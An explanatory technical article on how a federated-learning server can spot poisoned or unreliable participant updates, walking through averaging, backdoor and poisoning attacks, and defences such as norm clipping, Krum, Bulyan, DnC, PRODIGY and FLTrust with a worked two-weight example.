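# Evidence for detecting poisoned model updates in federated learning: measuring a participant's reliability from its uploaded weights

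## What a server receives from a participant, and what it can compare it with

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participant (many papers say "client") may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. It trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into the next version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), written at Google, named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm. It focused on phones, because people's photos and typed messages are excellent training data but often too private to collect. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses such as next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms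 at WeBank.

The server cannot inspect a participant's training examples or observe the training. If a participant is trying to ruin the shared model or plant unwanted behavior in it, the evidence has to come mainly from the weights the participant uploads.

### One training round

A round of federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, runs like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends each of them the current global weights, *w*.
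2. Each of these participants starts from *w* and trains on its own data for a set number of passes. After every small batch of examples it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are.
3. It uploads its new local weights, *wᵢ*.
4. The server averages the uploads, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

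Subtract the global weights from a participant's local weights and the result is its update: *uᵢ = wᵢ − w*. Since the server already has *w*, it makes no difference whether a participant uploads its weights or its update. With *n* participants counted equally, the new global weights are

*w*(new) = *w* + (*u₁* + *u₂* + … + *uₙ*) / *n*.

McMahan and colleagues weighted each participant by its share of the training examples, so a participant with 600 examples out of 6,000 gets a weight of one tenth. But the server must rely on each participant to report how many examples it has. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, use equal weights so that no participant can gain influence by exaggerating that number.

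Averaging neural networks works only if they start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of a pair performed badly if the two networks had started from different random weights, but better than either network if they had started from the same ones. A common start also makes updates comparable, because entry 40,000 in every participant's update describes a change to the same connection from the same starting value.

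Updates are long (one small image network in those experiments had 1,663,370 weights) and contain traces of the data used to compute them. McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple model with one input per word, an update's non-zero entries can reveal exactly which words a user typed. These traces compromise privacy, but they are also why an update can count as evidence about its sender. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, hides both the private information and the evidence.

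### What a dishonest participant may be after

McMahan and colleagues mention participants that send corrupted updates, but leave them outside the scope of their work. Later authors classify deliberate attacks by aim. Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower the shared model's accuracy in general. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen output for inputs that contain a particular feature, called the trigger, while it handles other inputs normally. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, gives the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them as birds, so that the model later classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. The trigger can also be a natural feature. An attacker can teach the model that all green cars are birds, and then nobody has to alter the pictures it sees later.

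Two numbers track these aims. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs that receive the attacker's output. Krauß and Dmitrienko call the second backdoor accuracy and count an attack as successful when it passes 60% in the global model. Attack success rate can also be measured without a trigger. In *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026), one type of attacker relabels class 1 as class 0, and the success rate is the fraction of class-1 test examples that the model then assigns to class 0. Successful untargeted poisoning lowers main-task accuracy, but a well-made backdoor barely changes it, so a server that tests its new model only on ordinary inputs will not detect the backdoor.

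Data poisoning means altering or relabelling the training examples and then training as instructed. Model poisoning means interfering with the training itself or editing the weights directly before the upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats data poisoning as a special case of manipulating the update, because altered data reach the server only as an altered update. The distinction therefore matters less for detection than for assigning blame, since someone who tampers with what a sensor records can poison the data of a participant whose owner is honest.

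Plain averaging does not resist any of this. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) repeats a one-line proof that a single participant who knows the others' updates can make the average equal any vector. This is the reason for checking updates before averaging them. An adaptive attacker, however, knows what the server measures and shapes the update to look normal on those measurements. Krauß and Dmitrienko complain that "adaptive" covers attackers of very different ability from one paper to the next, which makes claims of resistance hard to compare. Their own attacker knows all the code that runs on the server, including the defences.

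### An example with two weights

Real updates are too long to print, so this example uses a model with two weights and a round with five participants. Each update is a pair of numbers.

| Update | Value | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | honest |
| B | (0.8, 0.4) | honest |
| C | (1.2, 0.0) | honest |
| D | (0.2, 1.0) | honest, with unusual data |
| M | (−3.0, −0.6) | crude attacker |
| N | (0.6, −0.4) | careful attacker, who replaces M in a second scenario |

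D might be a children's clinic in a federation of general hospitals. It trains as instructed, but its patients differ from those of the other participants, so its update mainly changes the second weight. The four honest updates average (0.8, 0.4), which is the update the round would produce if nobody interfered.

M is A's update, reversed and tripled. With M in the round, the average of the five updates falls to (0.04, 0.20), so one participant in five cancels nearly all the movement in the first weight. With N instead, the average is (0.76, 0.24), so the first weight moves almost as it should and the second gets 60% of its proper movement. Without the right-hand column of the table, which a real server never has, M is still easy to pick out, but choosing between D and N is much harder.

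### From signal to decision

A server cannot judge an update in isolation, because a value such as 0.6 is large or small only relative to something else. The server therefore first computes a signal, which is a number or vector taken from the update or the uploaded model, and compares it with a reference. The comparison produces a score, which some methods develop into a reliability value, a measure of how much the server trusts the participant or its current update. Based on the score, the server accepts the update, gives it less weight or excludes it.

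In SafeFL, the method in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server creates a synthetic dataset and measures each uploaded model's loss on it. In one version, the server treats participants whose loss is below the median as benign and flags the rest as potentially malicious. This rule flags about half of the participants in every round, even when there is no attack.

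What the server must assume depends on what it compares an update with. Comparing participants with one another requires no outside data, but it assumes that attackers make up fewer than half of the participants and that honest updates resemble one another. Krauß and Dmitrienko require an honest majority in every round, which an honest majority in the whole population does not guarantee. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten participants at random, attackers will outnumber honest participants in about one round in six.

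A server with its own trusted data can check updates without relying on a majority of participants. It can run each uploaded model on that data, or train on the data itself and measure how closely each participant's update agrees with its own. Both methods assume that the server's data resemble the participants' data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* questions whether such data will always exist, and federated learning is attractive largely where they are hard to get. FLTrust, a defence that relies on a dataset held by the server, was among the strongest in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, who credit its success partly to a server model trained on the same distribution as the participants' data. A real operator would have to find matching data, which the benchmark provided.

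Finally, the server can compare an update with the same participant's earlier ones. This comparison is the least likely to count against D, whose update looks odd beside A's but may be ordinary for D. It requires the participant to return under the same identity and to have a useful earlier record. Phones often don't return. According to the same survey, a server that draws a few thousand devices per round from hundreds of millions is unlikely to see the same one twice. Among a handful of hospitals or banks, most take part in every round. Keeping records also conflicts with the original design, since McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates after use and suggested that participants could even send them anonymously.

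If an attacker is dishonest from the start, as in the tests of *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, the server has no earlier honest behavior to compare it with. Some methods follow a participant over time without looking at its weights. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) proposes watching each participant's training loss for stagnation or sudden jumps. But each participant reports its own loss, so the server is comparing one unverified report with earlier ones.

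### Honest participants with unusual data

The central difficulty is that participants' data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that their distribution differs from one participant to another. McMahan and colleagues regarded this as a defining characteristic of federated learning. In their formulation, the loss on one participant's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the loss on everyone's. A participant that follows the protocol exactly can therefore still upload weights unlike anyone else's.

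Poisoning changes the data a model learns from, or what it learns, and this changes the weights. Ordinary differences between participants, such as a children's clinic and a general hospital, change the weights in the same kind of way. Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that earlier tests hid this problem by giving all participants much the same uneven mix of classes. When they varied the mix between participants, leaving some classes out of some participants' data, none of the nine existing defences they tested remained effective.

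Work since 2023 has not solved the problem. *GShield* (2025) starts from the observation that honest updates vary widely because participants' data differ. *FedGuard* (2025) reports that very uneven data weaken both usual approaches, comparing participants with each other and comparing them with trusted data. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences, and every one worked better against model poisoning when the participants' data were alike.

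Loosening the threshold does not solve this, because a server tolerant enough to accept D is also more likely to accept N. A stricter server produces false positives, meaning it flags honest participants as malicious, and it flags some participants more often than others. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that a robust method may mistake a "long tail of users" for noise. If the server excludes the children's clinic, the shared model gets worse at treating children, even without an attacker.

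### Malicious or merely unreliable

Not all bad updates come from attackers. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues mention software bugs and transmission errors. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* adds low-resolution cameras, users who accidentally mislabel data, and preprocessing faults such as inverted pixels. The server cannot see these preprocessing faults directly because it never sees the images. According to the survey, such failures will probably do less damage than attacks, but they may well be more common.

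The share of wrong labels in a participant's data is a poor guide to intent. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* replaces 50% or 80% of the labels of its noisy but honest participants with random wrong ones. Its attacker relabels class 1 as class 0, which would change only 10% of the labels in an evenly divided ten-class dataset. The pattern of errors differs, because accidental errors scatter over many classes while the attacker's all turn class 1 into class 0.

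In *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022) argued that the server should treat malicious and unreliable participants differently, and tried to tell them apart. For example, a cheap camera may take blurred pictures but be the only one that captures a rare class. Their method excludes participants it judges malicious and keeps the unreliable ones at half weight. They tested it with 40 participants on two datasets of small images, and made participants unreliable by blurring half of their pictures and training on only 30% of their data. In a run with 11 attackers, the method had identified all the unreliable participants by the fifth or sixth round.

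There were three of them, so this is thin evidence. The attackers also attacked in every round and planted no backdoors. Gupta and colleagues concede that participants who add random noise to their updates look very much like participants with poor data. The result is early and comes from small models. The 2026 energy-based paper still sets up its noisy participants and its attackers separately, so the harder case, where both are present together, remains untested.

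Free riders are dishonest but don't mean to harm the model. They want the finished model, or a reward for helping to train it, without contributing anything. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the notion, and *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) describes the simplest form, in which the participant sends back the global weights unchanged. Its update is (0, 0), which simple checks catch, though free riders can disguise it with random changes. Adding a zero update to the four honest updates in the example would shrink the average from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.64, 0.32), so the model would still learn the right thing, but a fifth more slowly.

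*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) separates static free riders, who never train, from dynamic ones, who may train honestly in the early rounds and stop later, perhaps only intermittently. A good early record therefore doesn't guarantee that a participant will keep training. Early signs of free riding can also be unreliable. In the experiments of *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026), with one free rider among five participants, detection was accurate in the middle and late phases of training but weaker at the start, when the method sometimes flagged an honest participant instead. By the time detection becomes accurate, the free rider has already received many versions of the model.

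## The length of an update and its distance from the others

The length of an update takes the least computation of any signal. The server calculates it as the Euclidean norm, written ‖*u*‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the two-weight example, A has length √(1.0² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02, and the other honest updates have lengths of 0.89 (B), 1.20 (C) and 1.02 (D). M, the crude attacker, has a much longer update, at 3.06. N, the careful attacker, has the shortest, at 0.72, so a check for excessive length would not flag it.

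### Clipping long updates

A server can act on length without accusing anyone. In norm clipping it sets a maximum length *c* and shortens any longer update to *c*, keeping its direction:

clipped *u* = *u* · min(1, *c* / ‖*u*‖).

With *c* = 1.2, the honest updates don't change and M shrinks to (−1.18, −0.24). The five updates then average (0.40, 0.27) instead of (0.04, 0.20), so the first weight moves half as far as it should rather than a twentieth as far. In general, one participant out of *n* can move the average by at most *c*/*n* per round. This limits the damage but doesn't test whether an update is honest, and an attacker who takes part in every round can do that much damage each time.

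The server also has to choose the limit *c*, but update lengths vary even among honest participants. A participant with ten times as many examples takes ten times as many training steps per pass and will usually move further from the starting weights. A low limit restricts such participants along with the attackers, while a high one has no effect on either.

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) tested a refinement called centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result, measures how far each update lies from it, shortens any difference that exceeds a fixed limit, here 10, and repeats the procedure three times. In one test, three of ten participants sent the average of the honest updates, reversed and enlarged at least tenfold. The model, which sorted images into ten classes, ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, although all participants had similar data.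 The limit was probably far too high for that network.

Even a perfectly chosen limit on an update's length does not restrict its direction. If a participant trains honestly and then reverses the sign of every entry, the length stays the same. When three of ten participants did this in the experiments of Ergisi and colleagues, with very uneven data and plain averaging, accuracy again fell to 10%. It fell only to between 52% and 64% when participants smoothed their updates over successive steps.

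Short updates can also do harm. In the same experiments, some attackers reversed the average honest update, shrank it to at most a tenth of its length and sent the result. One defence, the trimmed mean, discards the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. On uneven data, the model trained with this defence ended at about 10% accuracy against the short updates and 58% against the enlarged ones. A plausible reason is that honest updates pointed in many directions, so the very short updates lay in the middle and the trimmed mean kept them.

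### Distance and the Krum score

The distance between two updates is the length of their difference. A and B differ by (0.2, −0.2), so their squared distance is 0.08. C and D, both honest, have a squared distance of 2.00.

Two attackers working together can defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) explains how. ("Byzantine", in this literature, describes a participant that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.) One attacker sends a remote update that pulls the centre of the whole set away from the honest participants, and the other sends an update at the displaced centre, which the rule then selects. Another option is to search for the most compact group of updates, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of participants.

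Their compromise is called Krum, and they also published it later that year in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. Let *n* be the number of updates and *f* the assumed number of attackers. The Krum score of an update is the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. The server takes the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and ignores the rest.

Each update is scored against only its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours so that a distant attacker cannot inflate an honest participant's score. This leaves out *f* + 1 of the *n* − 1 other updates. At most *f* of those can come from attackers, so at least one comes from an honest participant. Any attacker's update among the neighbours counted must be at least as close as that honest one.

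With five updates and *f* = 1, the server counts the two nearest neighbours.

| Update | Length | Krum score when M takes part | Krum score when N takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 1.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| M | 3.06 | 28.24 | – |
| N | 0.72 | – | 1.04 |

M's score is 14 times the next highest. When N replaces M, the highest score belongs to D, an honest children's clinic with unusual data. A server that excludes the participant with the highest score will then exclude D and keep N, the attacker.

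Krum would select A in both scenarios, which is safe here but wasteful, because the server discards the updates from three other honest participants. Multi-Krum instead averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites many papers suggesting that practitioners prefer it to Krum. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) reports that, with no attack, Krum reached 53.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, while Multi-Krum reached 67.6% with the same network.

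With *m* = 4, Multi-Krum removes M and recovers the honest average of (0.8, 0.4) exactly. Against N, it keeps A, B, C and N, whose average is (0.90, 0.05), so the second weight moves only one eighth as far as it should. Averaging with no defence gave (0.76, 0.24), which is less than half as far from the honest average. N causes some of Multi-Krum's error, but most of it comes from removing D.

### The assumptions behind Krum

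The server has to estimate *f*. Too low an estimate leaves attackers in the average, and too high an estimate excludes honest participants. Multi-Krum with *m* = *n* − *f* drops *f* participants in every round, even when no one is attacking.

The right value of *f*, the number of attackers Krum allows for, may also change from round to round. In one set of experiments by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, ten of 50 participants were malicious and the server drew ten participants per round. Krum requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so with ten updates it can allow for at most three attackers, and a random draw includes more than three in roughly one round in ten. Still, the attacks did less damage here than when everyone took part, because many rounds contained few attackers.

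Blanchard and colleagues proved that under certain conditions Krum's result points, on average, broadly the same way as the true gradient *g*, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Besides the limit on *f*, honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution, and they must not be too spread out. If σ is the standard deviation of each of the *d* entries, the total honest spread is √*d* · σ, and the condition is

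η · √*d* · σ < ‖*g*‖, where η = √( 2 ( *n* − *f* + [ *f*(*n* − *f* − 2) + *f*²(*n* − *f* − 1) ] / (*n* − 2*f* − 2) ) ).

For *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, η is about 4.2. The four honest updates in the example have a root-mean-square distance of 0.53 from their average, which has length 0.89. The example fails the condition because 4.2 × 0.53 is 2.2, well above 0.89. The condition is stricter for larger federations. With 50 participants and ten attackers, η is almost 20, so the honest spread would have to be below about 5% of the gradient's length.

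The proof reduces the spread by computing each gradient on more examples, which shrinks it by a factor of the square root of the batch size. This reduces random noise within a participant's data but not the differences between participants, such as a children's clinic and a general hospital. The proof excludes those differences by assuming that all the data come from a single distribution.

### Distance in a million dimensions

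With only two weights, as in the example, any large change to a weight shows up clearly in the total distance. In a real network, the distance sums over a million or more weights, so a single change can be too small to notice in the total.

Suppose honest updates scatter independently around a common average, with standard deviation σ in each of their *d* weights. The squared distance between two of them averages 2*d*σ² and fluctuates from pair to pair by about √(8*d*) σ², which is √(2/*d*) of the average distance squared. For two weights this ratio is 100%, so some honest pairs are far closer than others. For the network of 1,310,922 weights that Ergisi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it is 0.12%, so an update's nearest and farthest neighbours are at almost the same distance.

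If one participant shifts a single weight by 50 standard deviations, the change is obvious to anyone who looks at that weight alone. But it adds only 2,500σ² to the participant's squared distance from everyone else, while ordinary fluctuation between honest pairs is about 3,200σ², so the shift is hard to detect from the distance. The numbers for a real network would differ because real weights do not vary independently, but honest participants with different data also fluctuate much more than this calculation allows.

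El Mhamdi and colleagues identified this weakness in 2018. As Shejwalkar and Houmansadr summarise it, one entry of an update can grow roughly in proportion to √*d* while the whole update stays close to the honest ones, and this is enough to stop training from succeeding. El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, which selects updates much as Multi-Krum does and then takes a trimmed mean of each weight across the selected updates. Bulyan catches a single extreme weight, but its guarantee requires at least 4*f* + 3 participants, so attackers must make up less than a quarter of them.

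### Shifts inside the honest spread

Checking each weight separately does not detect a poisoned update if every weight looks normal. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many weights, all in a consistent direction, could defeat Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. Earlier defences were designed on the assumption that an attacker must send an update far from the honest average to do damage.

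Distance fails here because a poisoned update can be closer to all the honest updates than they are to one another. By the arithmetic of the previous section, two honest updates have a squared distance of about 2*d*σ², because both contain random noise. An update without noise of its own, placed half a standard deviation from the average in every weight, has a squared distance of only 1.25*d*σ² from each honest update. Krum gives lower, better scores to updates that are closer to others. If several attackers send the same update, their distances to each other are zero, which lowers their scores further.

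In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a fifth of the participants shifted their weights by one standard deviation. The small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack reduced that accuracy by a relative 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum, which ended at about 20%. In a separate run, Baruch and colleagues applied the same shift to every participant and used plain averaging with no defence, and the model reached 20.9%. Krum therefore performed about as badly with one attacker in five as plain averaging did when every participant was an attacker, presumably because the server kept choosing a malicious update and discarding the honest ones.

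Much smaller shifts were enough to plant a backdoor. In a test on CIFAR-10, 12 of the 51 participants were attackers, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of the picture. The attack success rate was 81% under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum. It was only 7% under plain averaging, because the updates from the 39 honest participants diluted those from the attackers. Plain averaging still isn't a safe alternative, since a stronger version of the attack reached 100% success against it on the simpler task of recognising handwritten digits, while main-task accuracy stayed at 95.6%.

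The attackers also didn't need to see anyone else's update. All participants had data from the same distribution, so the attackers could estimate the honest average and spread from their own data. The honest updates still varied enough to conceal malicious ones, even though similar data usually make defence easier.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr studied how much damage a malicious update can do while staying within the spread of the honest updates, without assuming that the attacker knows the server's rule. Their Min-Max attack keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Their Min-Sum attack keeps the sum of the malicious update's squared distances to the honest updates no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update. Each attack does as much damage as its limit allows.

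In the two-weight example, the attacker's update N satisfies the Min-Sum limit only because one honest participant's update, D, is unusual. N's squared distances to the four honest updates total 3.84, while D's squared distances to the other honest updates total 4.00. Without D, the largest honest total would be 0.40 and N's would be 1.72, well above the limit.

In tests with 50 participants, a fifth of them malicious, Min-Max lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 31.7 percentage points and Bulyan's by 40.6, although the attackers knew neither the honest updates nor the server's rule. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered them by 19.7 and 30.0 points. The losses were larger on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each participant holds one person's handwriting. When attackers could see the honest updates, Min-Max lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy there by 79.5 points,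 from 86.6%.

Min-Max barely reduced Krum's accuracy on the same handwriting data. Honest updates there differ so much that Min-Max's distance limit allowed malicious updates far from most of them. Krum could avoid these because it needs only one update with close neighbours. But its accuracy was just 69.3% before any attack. Min-Sum's stricter limit keeps malicious updates closer to the centre, and it lowered Krum's accuracy by 9.8 points when the attacker knew the honest updates. No single radius was the most harmful against every rule.

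### Looking for the direction of greatest disagreement

A distance adds up disagreement in all directions. If the attackers all push the same way, their shift may be small beside the total but large along that one line. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built a defence on this idea and called it DnC, for Divide-and-Conquer. It works as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset of the weights and keeps only those entries of each update. The exact computation would be too expensive on all of them.
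2. It subtracts the average of the shortened updates from each one, so that they are centred on zero.
3. It finds the direction along which the centred updates vary most. This is the top singular direction, from a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition.
4. It projects each centred update onto that direction and squares the result, which gives the update's outlier score.
5. It drops the updates with the highest scores. The number dropped is a fixed multiple of the assumed number of attackers.

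The server repeats this with other random subsets and averages, in full, the updates that survived every repetition.

The difference from Krum is clearest with many participants. Random disagreement among honest participants spreads over thousands of directions and contributes little to any one of them, so a malicious shift shared along a single direction can dominate there even when the overall distances between updates look normal.

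DnC greatly reduced the damage from poisoned updates in the paper that introduced it. Against the strongest attack tried on each defence, including one designed for DnC, the largest loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 36.8 points under the best earlier rule to 6.1. The paper also reports an improvement from 11.6 points to 1.8 on a dataset of shopping records, but this overstates the gain, because an earlier rule that compares the directions of updates never lost more than 3.4 points on that dataset in the same tests. That rule collapsed on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, so DnC's advantage is real but smaller on the easy tasks.

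The theoretical guarantee again covers only honest updates drawn independently from one distribution. The claimed improvement on FEMNIST, whose participants differ, applies to attackers who cannot see the honest updates.

The two-weight example shows how DnC can fail. Both weights fit in the calculation, so step 1 is unnecessary. With M present, M scores 9.87 and the next highest, C, scores 1.19. With N present, the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from N and C towards D. D then scores 0.88, N 0.22, C 0.18, and A and B almost nothing, so DnC removes D, just as Krum would. The calculation finds the largest disagreement in the round, but it doesn't show whether an attack or a participant's unusual data caused it.

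### Treating closeness as suspicious

Colluding attackers often send the same update, while honest participants rarely produce nearly identical ones because they train on different examples. Defences since 2025 therefore treat close similarity between updates as a sign of an attack, whereas Krum is more likely to accept updates that agree closely.

*PRODIGY* gives each participant a reliability value that is the product of two factors. The proximity factor is the inverse of the sum of squared distances to the participant's neighbours, leaving out the *f* − 1 nearest and the *f* farthest, so colluders gain little from being close to each other. The dissimilarity factor is the spread of the participant and its *f* − 1 nearest neighbours divided by the length of their average, so a group of near-copies gets a value close to zero. The server excludes the *f* participants with the lowest reliability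 values and weights the others by theirs.

PRODIGY's advantage was large where older defences had failed. With three attackers among ten participants, very uneven CIFAR-10 data and ten local steps per round, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* left five established defences at 10% to 24% accuracy. PRODIGY reached 66%, against 75% without an attack. With 100 participants on FEMNIST, it kept 88%, while the others ended at 4% to 22%. Ergisi and colleagues had strengthened the older defences for this comparison by first mixing each update with its nearest neighbours.

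PRODIGY's weakest results came against attackers who reversed their own updates. These attackers don't send identical updates, because each reverses a different one. On the uneven CIFAR-10 data, with updates smoothed over time, PRODIGY reached 47% against them, compared with 64% for plain averaging. In one such run, Ergisi and colleagues found that a malicious update was closer to an honest participant's update than another honest update was. The same happens in the two-weight example, where N is nearer to C than D is.

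In that smoothed setting, PRODIGY also did worse than several older defences when there was no attack, reaching 66% against their roughly 77%. It works best when the server knows *f* accurately, and its dissimilarity factor needs an assumed *f* of at least two because a single update has no spread. The paper leaves PRODIGY's performance against colluders who plan around the uniformity check to later research.

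*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (Ferenczi, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) returns to the search for the most compact group of updates, which Blanchard and colleagues had rejected because it required too much computation. It expresses the search as an optimisation problem over yes-or-no choices, a form suited to quantum annealers, which are machines built to find combinations that minimise a function. Before measuring distances, the method keeps only the 1,000 weights on which participants disagree most. The experiments were small and used a simulation of annealing on a conventional computer.

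With 15 participants, three of them malicious, the method labelled 95.1% of participants correctly against a refined version of the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, compared with 81.3% for Multi-Krum. These percentages make both methods look better than they are, because each keeps exactly 12 participants, and choosing 12 at random would give 68% on average. Over 30 rounds, Multi-Krum missed 42 of the 90 chances to exclude an attacker, and the new method missed 11.

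The compact-group search did worse than Multi-Krum on simple attacks and got worse with 100 participants, where attackers can form a tight group. Ferenczi and colleagues added a penalty for pairs that are suspiciously similar and a check for when to use the search at all. Against attackers who changed 5% of the weights, accuracy rose from Multi-Krum's 72.0% to 95.2%. Against the refined attack, it rose from 80.4% to 85.2%, so about seven of the 20 attackers still got through in an average round. These runs lasted five rounds on handwritten digits, with thresholds tuned by experiment.

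### A limit on comparing participants

Better scoring can reduce the error but cannot remove it. Bareilles and colleagues measure how far a rule's result can lie from the honest average, relative to the honest spread. Their robustness coefficient is the worst possible value of

(squared distance from the result to the honest average) / (average squared distance of honest updates from that average).

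Any rule that combines *n* updates without knowing which *f* are malicious has a coefficient of at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). This minimum is 1/3 when one participant in five is an attacker, and 2 when two in five are. The permitted error grows with the spread of the honest updates, so more varied data among participants necessarily gives attackers more room for manipulation.

For Multi-Krum with *m* = *n* − *f*, the coefficient is at least four times the minimum, provided attackers make up less than a third of participants. An upper bound shows that the error stays finite. With five participants, one of them an attacker, the two bounds put the coefficient between 1.3 and 4.4. Bareilles and colleagues present the upper bound as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, though *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a bound for a slightly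 altered version.

The example constructed for the factor of four needs only one weight. Suppose there are ten participants and the server assumes two are attackers. Two participants send −1, six send 0 and two send 0.99. The pair at −1 is slightly further from the rest, so Multi-Krum drops it and averages the other eight, which gives about +0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers whichever pair is malicious. If it is the pair at −1, dropping it was right. If it is the pair at 0.99, the honest average is −0.25 and the model has moved in the wrong direction.

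## The direction of an update

If a participant reverses every entry of its update, the length stays the same but the update now pushes the model the opposite way. To detect this, a server has to measure direction. The usual signal is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ · ‖*v*‖).

Here *u* · *v* is the inner product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Many methods use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine.

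In the two-weight example, the honest updates average (0.8, 0.4). The inner product of A with this average is 1.0 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.88, and the product of their lengths is 0.91, so the cosine is 0.96.

| Update | Cosine with the honest average | Cosine with the average of A, B, C, D and N |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| N | 0.50 | 0.63 |
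| M | −0.96 | – |

M stands out clearly when updates are compared by their angle from the honest average. N ranks slightly worse than D, at 60° compared with 52°, whereas Krum's distances ranked D as worse than N.

A real server doesn't have the honest average. If it uses the average of all five updates instead, N pulls that average towards itself and away from D. The ranking reverses again, and the children's clinic looks more suspicious than the attacker.

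*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reference. Its method is meant to let outsiders check, by cryptographic proof, that the server filtered the updates correctly. The server computes the cosine between each participant's update and the average of all the updates, because inner products take little computation to prove and comparing every pair of participants would take too much. Participants scale their updates to a standard length before submitting them, and the server checks the length. It then excludes participants whose cosine is below a fixed threshold or, in one variant, below the mean cosine.

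If the threshold is the mean (0.81 in the example), the server excludes both N and D. With only the four honest participants, the mean is 0.87 and the server still excludes D. Lesaignoux and colleagues recognise that a rule that always splits participants into two groups can discard up to half of the honest ones when nobody attacks, and they add a test for whether to split.

They also propose weighting the accepted participants by 1/(1 − cosine). This formula turns tiny differences between cosines near 1 into large differences in weight. In the example with N, it would give A about 84% of the total weight, although B and C are just as honest.

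### What a distance guarantee leaves open

A small training step lowers the loss only if it has a positive inner product with the direction in which the loss falls. Most guarantees for distance-based rules limit how far the combined update can be from the true one. *Fall of Empires* (2019) pointed out that this isn't enough to ensure a positive inner product. If the true update has length 1 and the guarantee allows an error of 1.2, the combined update may be a short step backwards.

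The paper uses the term "inner-product manipulation" for attacks that exploit this gap. These attacks broke Krum and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each weight. The gap closes only if the permitted error is smaller than the length of the true update, which is often not the case when honest updates differ widely.

The update (−0.08, −0.04) is the honest average reversed and shrunk to a tenth of its length. It lies within 1.28 of every honest update in the example, while the honest updates C and D lie 1.41 apart. Its distances from the honest updates are therefore unremarkable, but its cosine with the honest average is −1.

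### Comparing participants with the server's own update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean dataset of its own, which they call the root dataset. It can have as few as 100 examples. They mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such data. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The server trains on the root dataset, starting from the same global weights as everyone else, and obtains its own update, *g₀*.
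2. It computes each participant's cosine with *g₀* and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the participant's trust score.
3. It rescales every participant's update to the length of *g₀*.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

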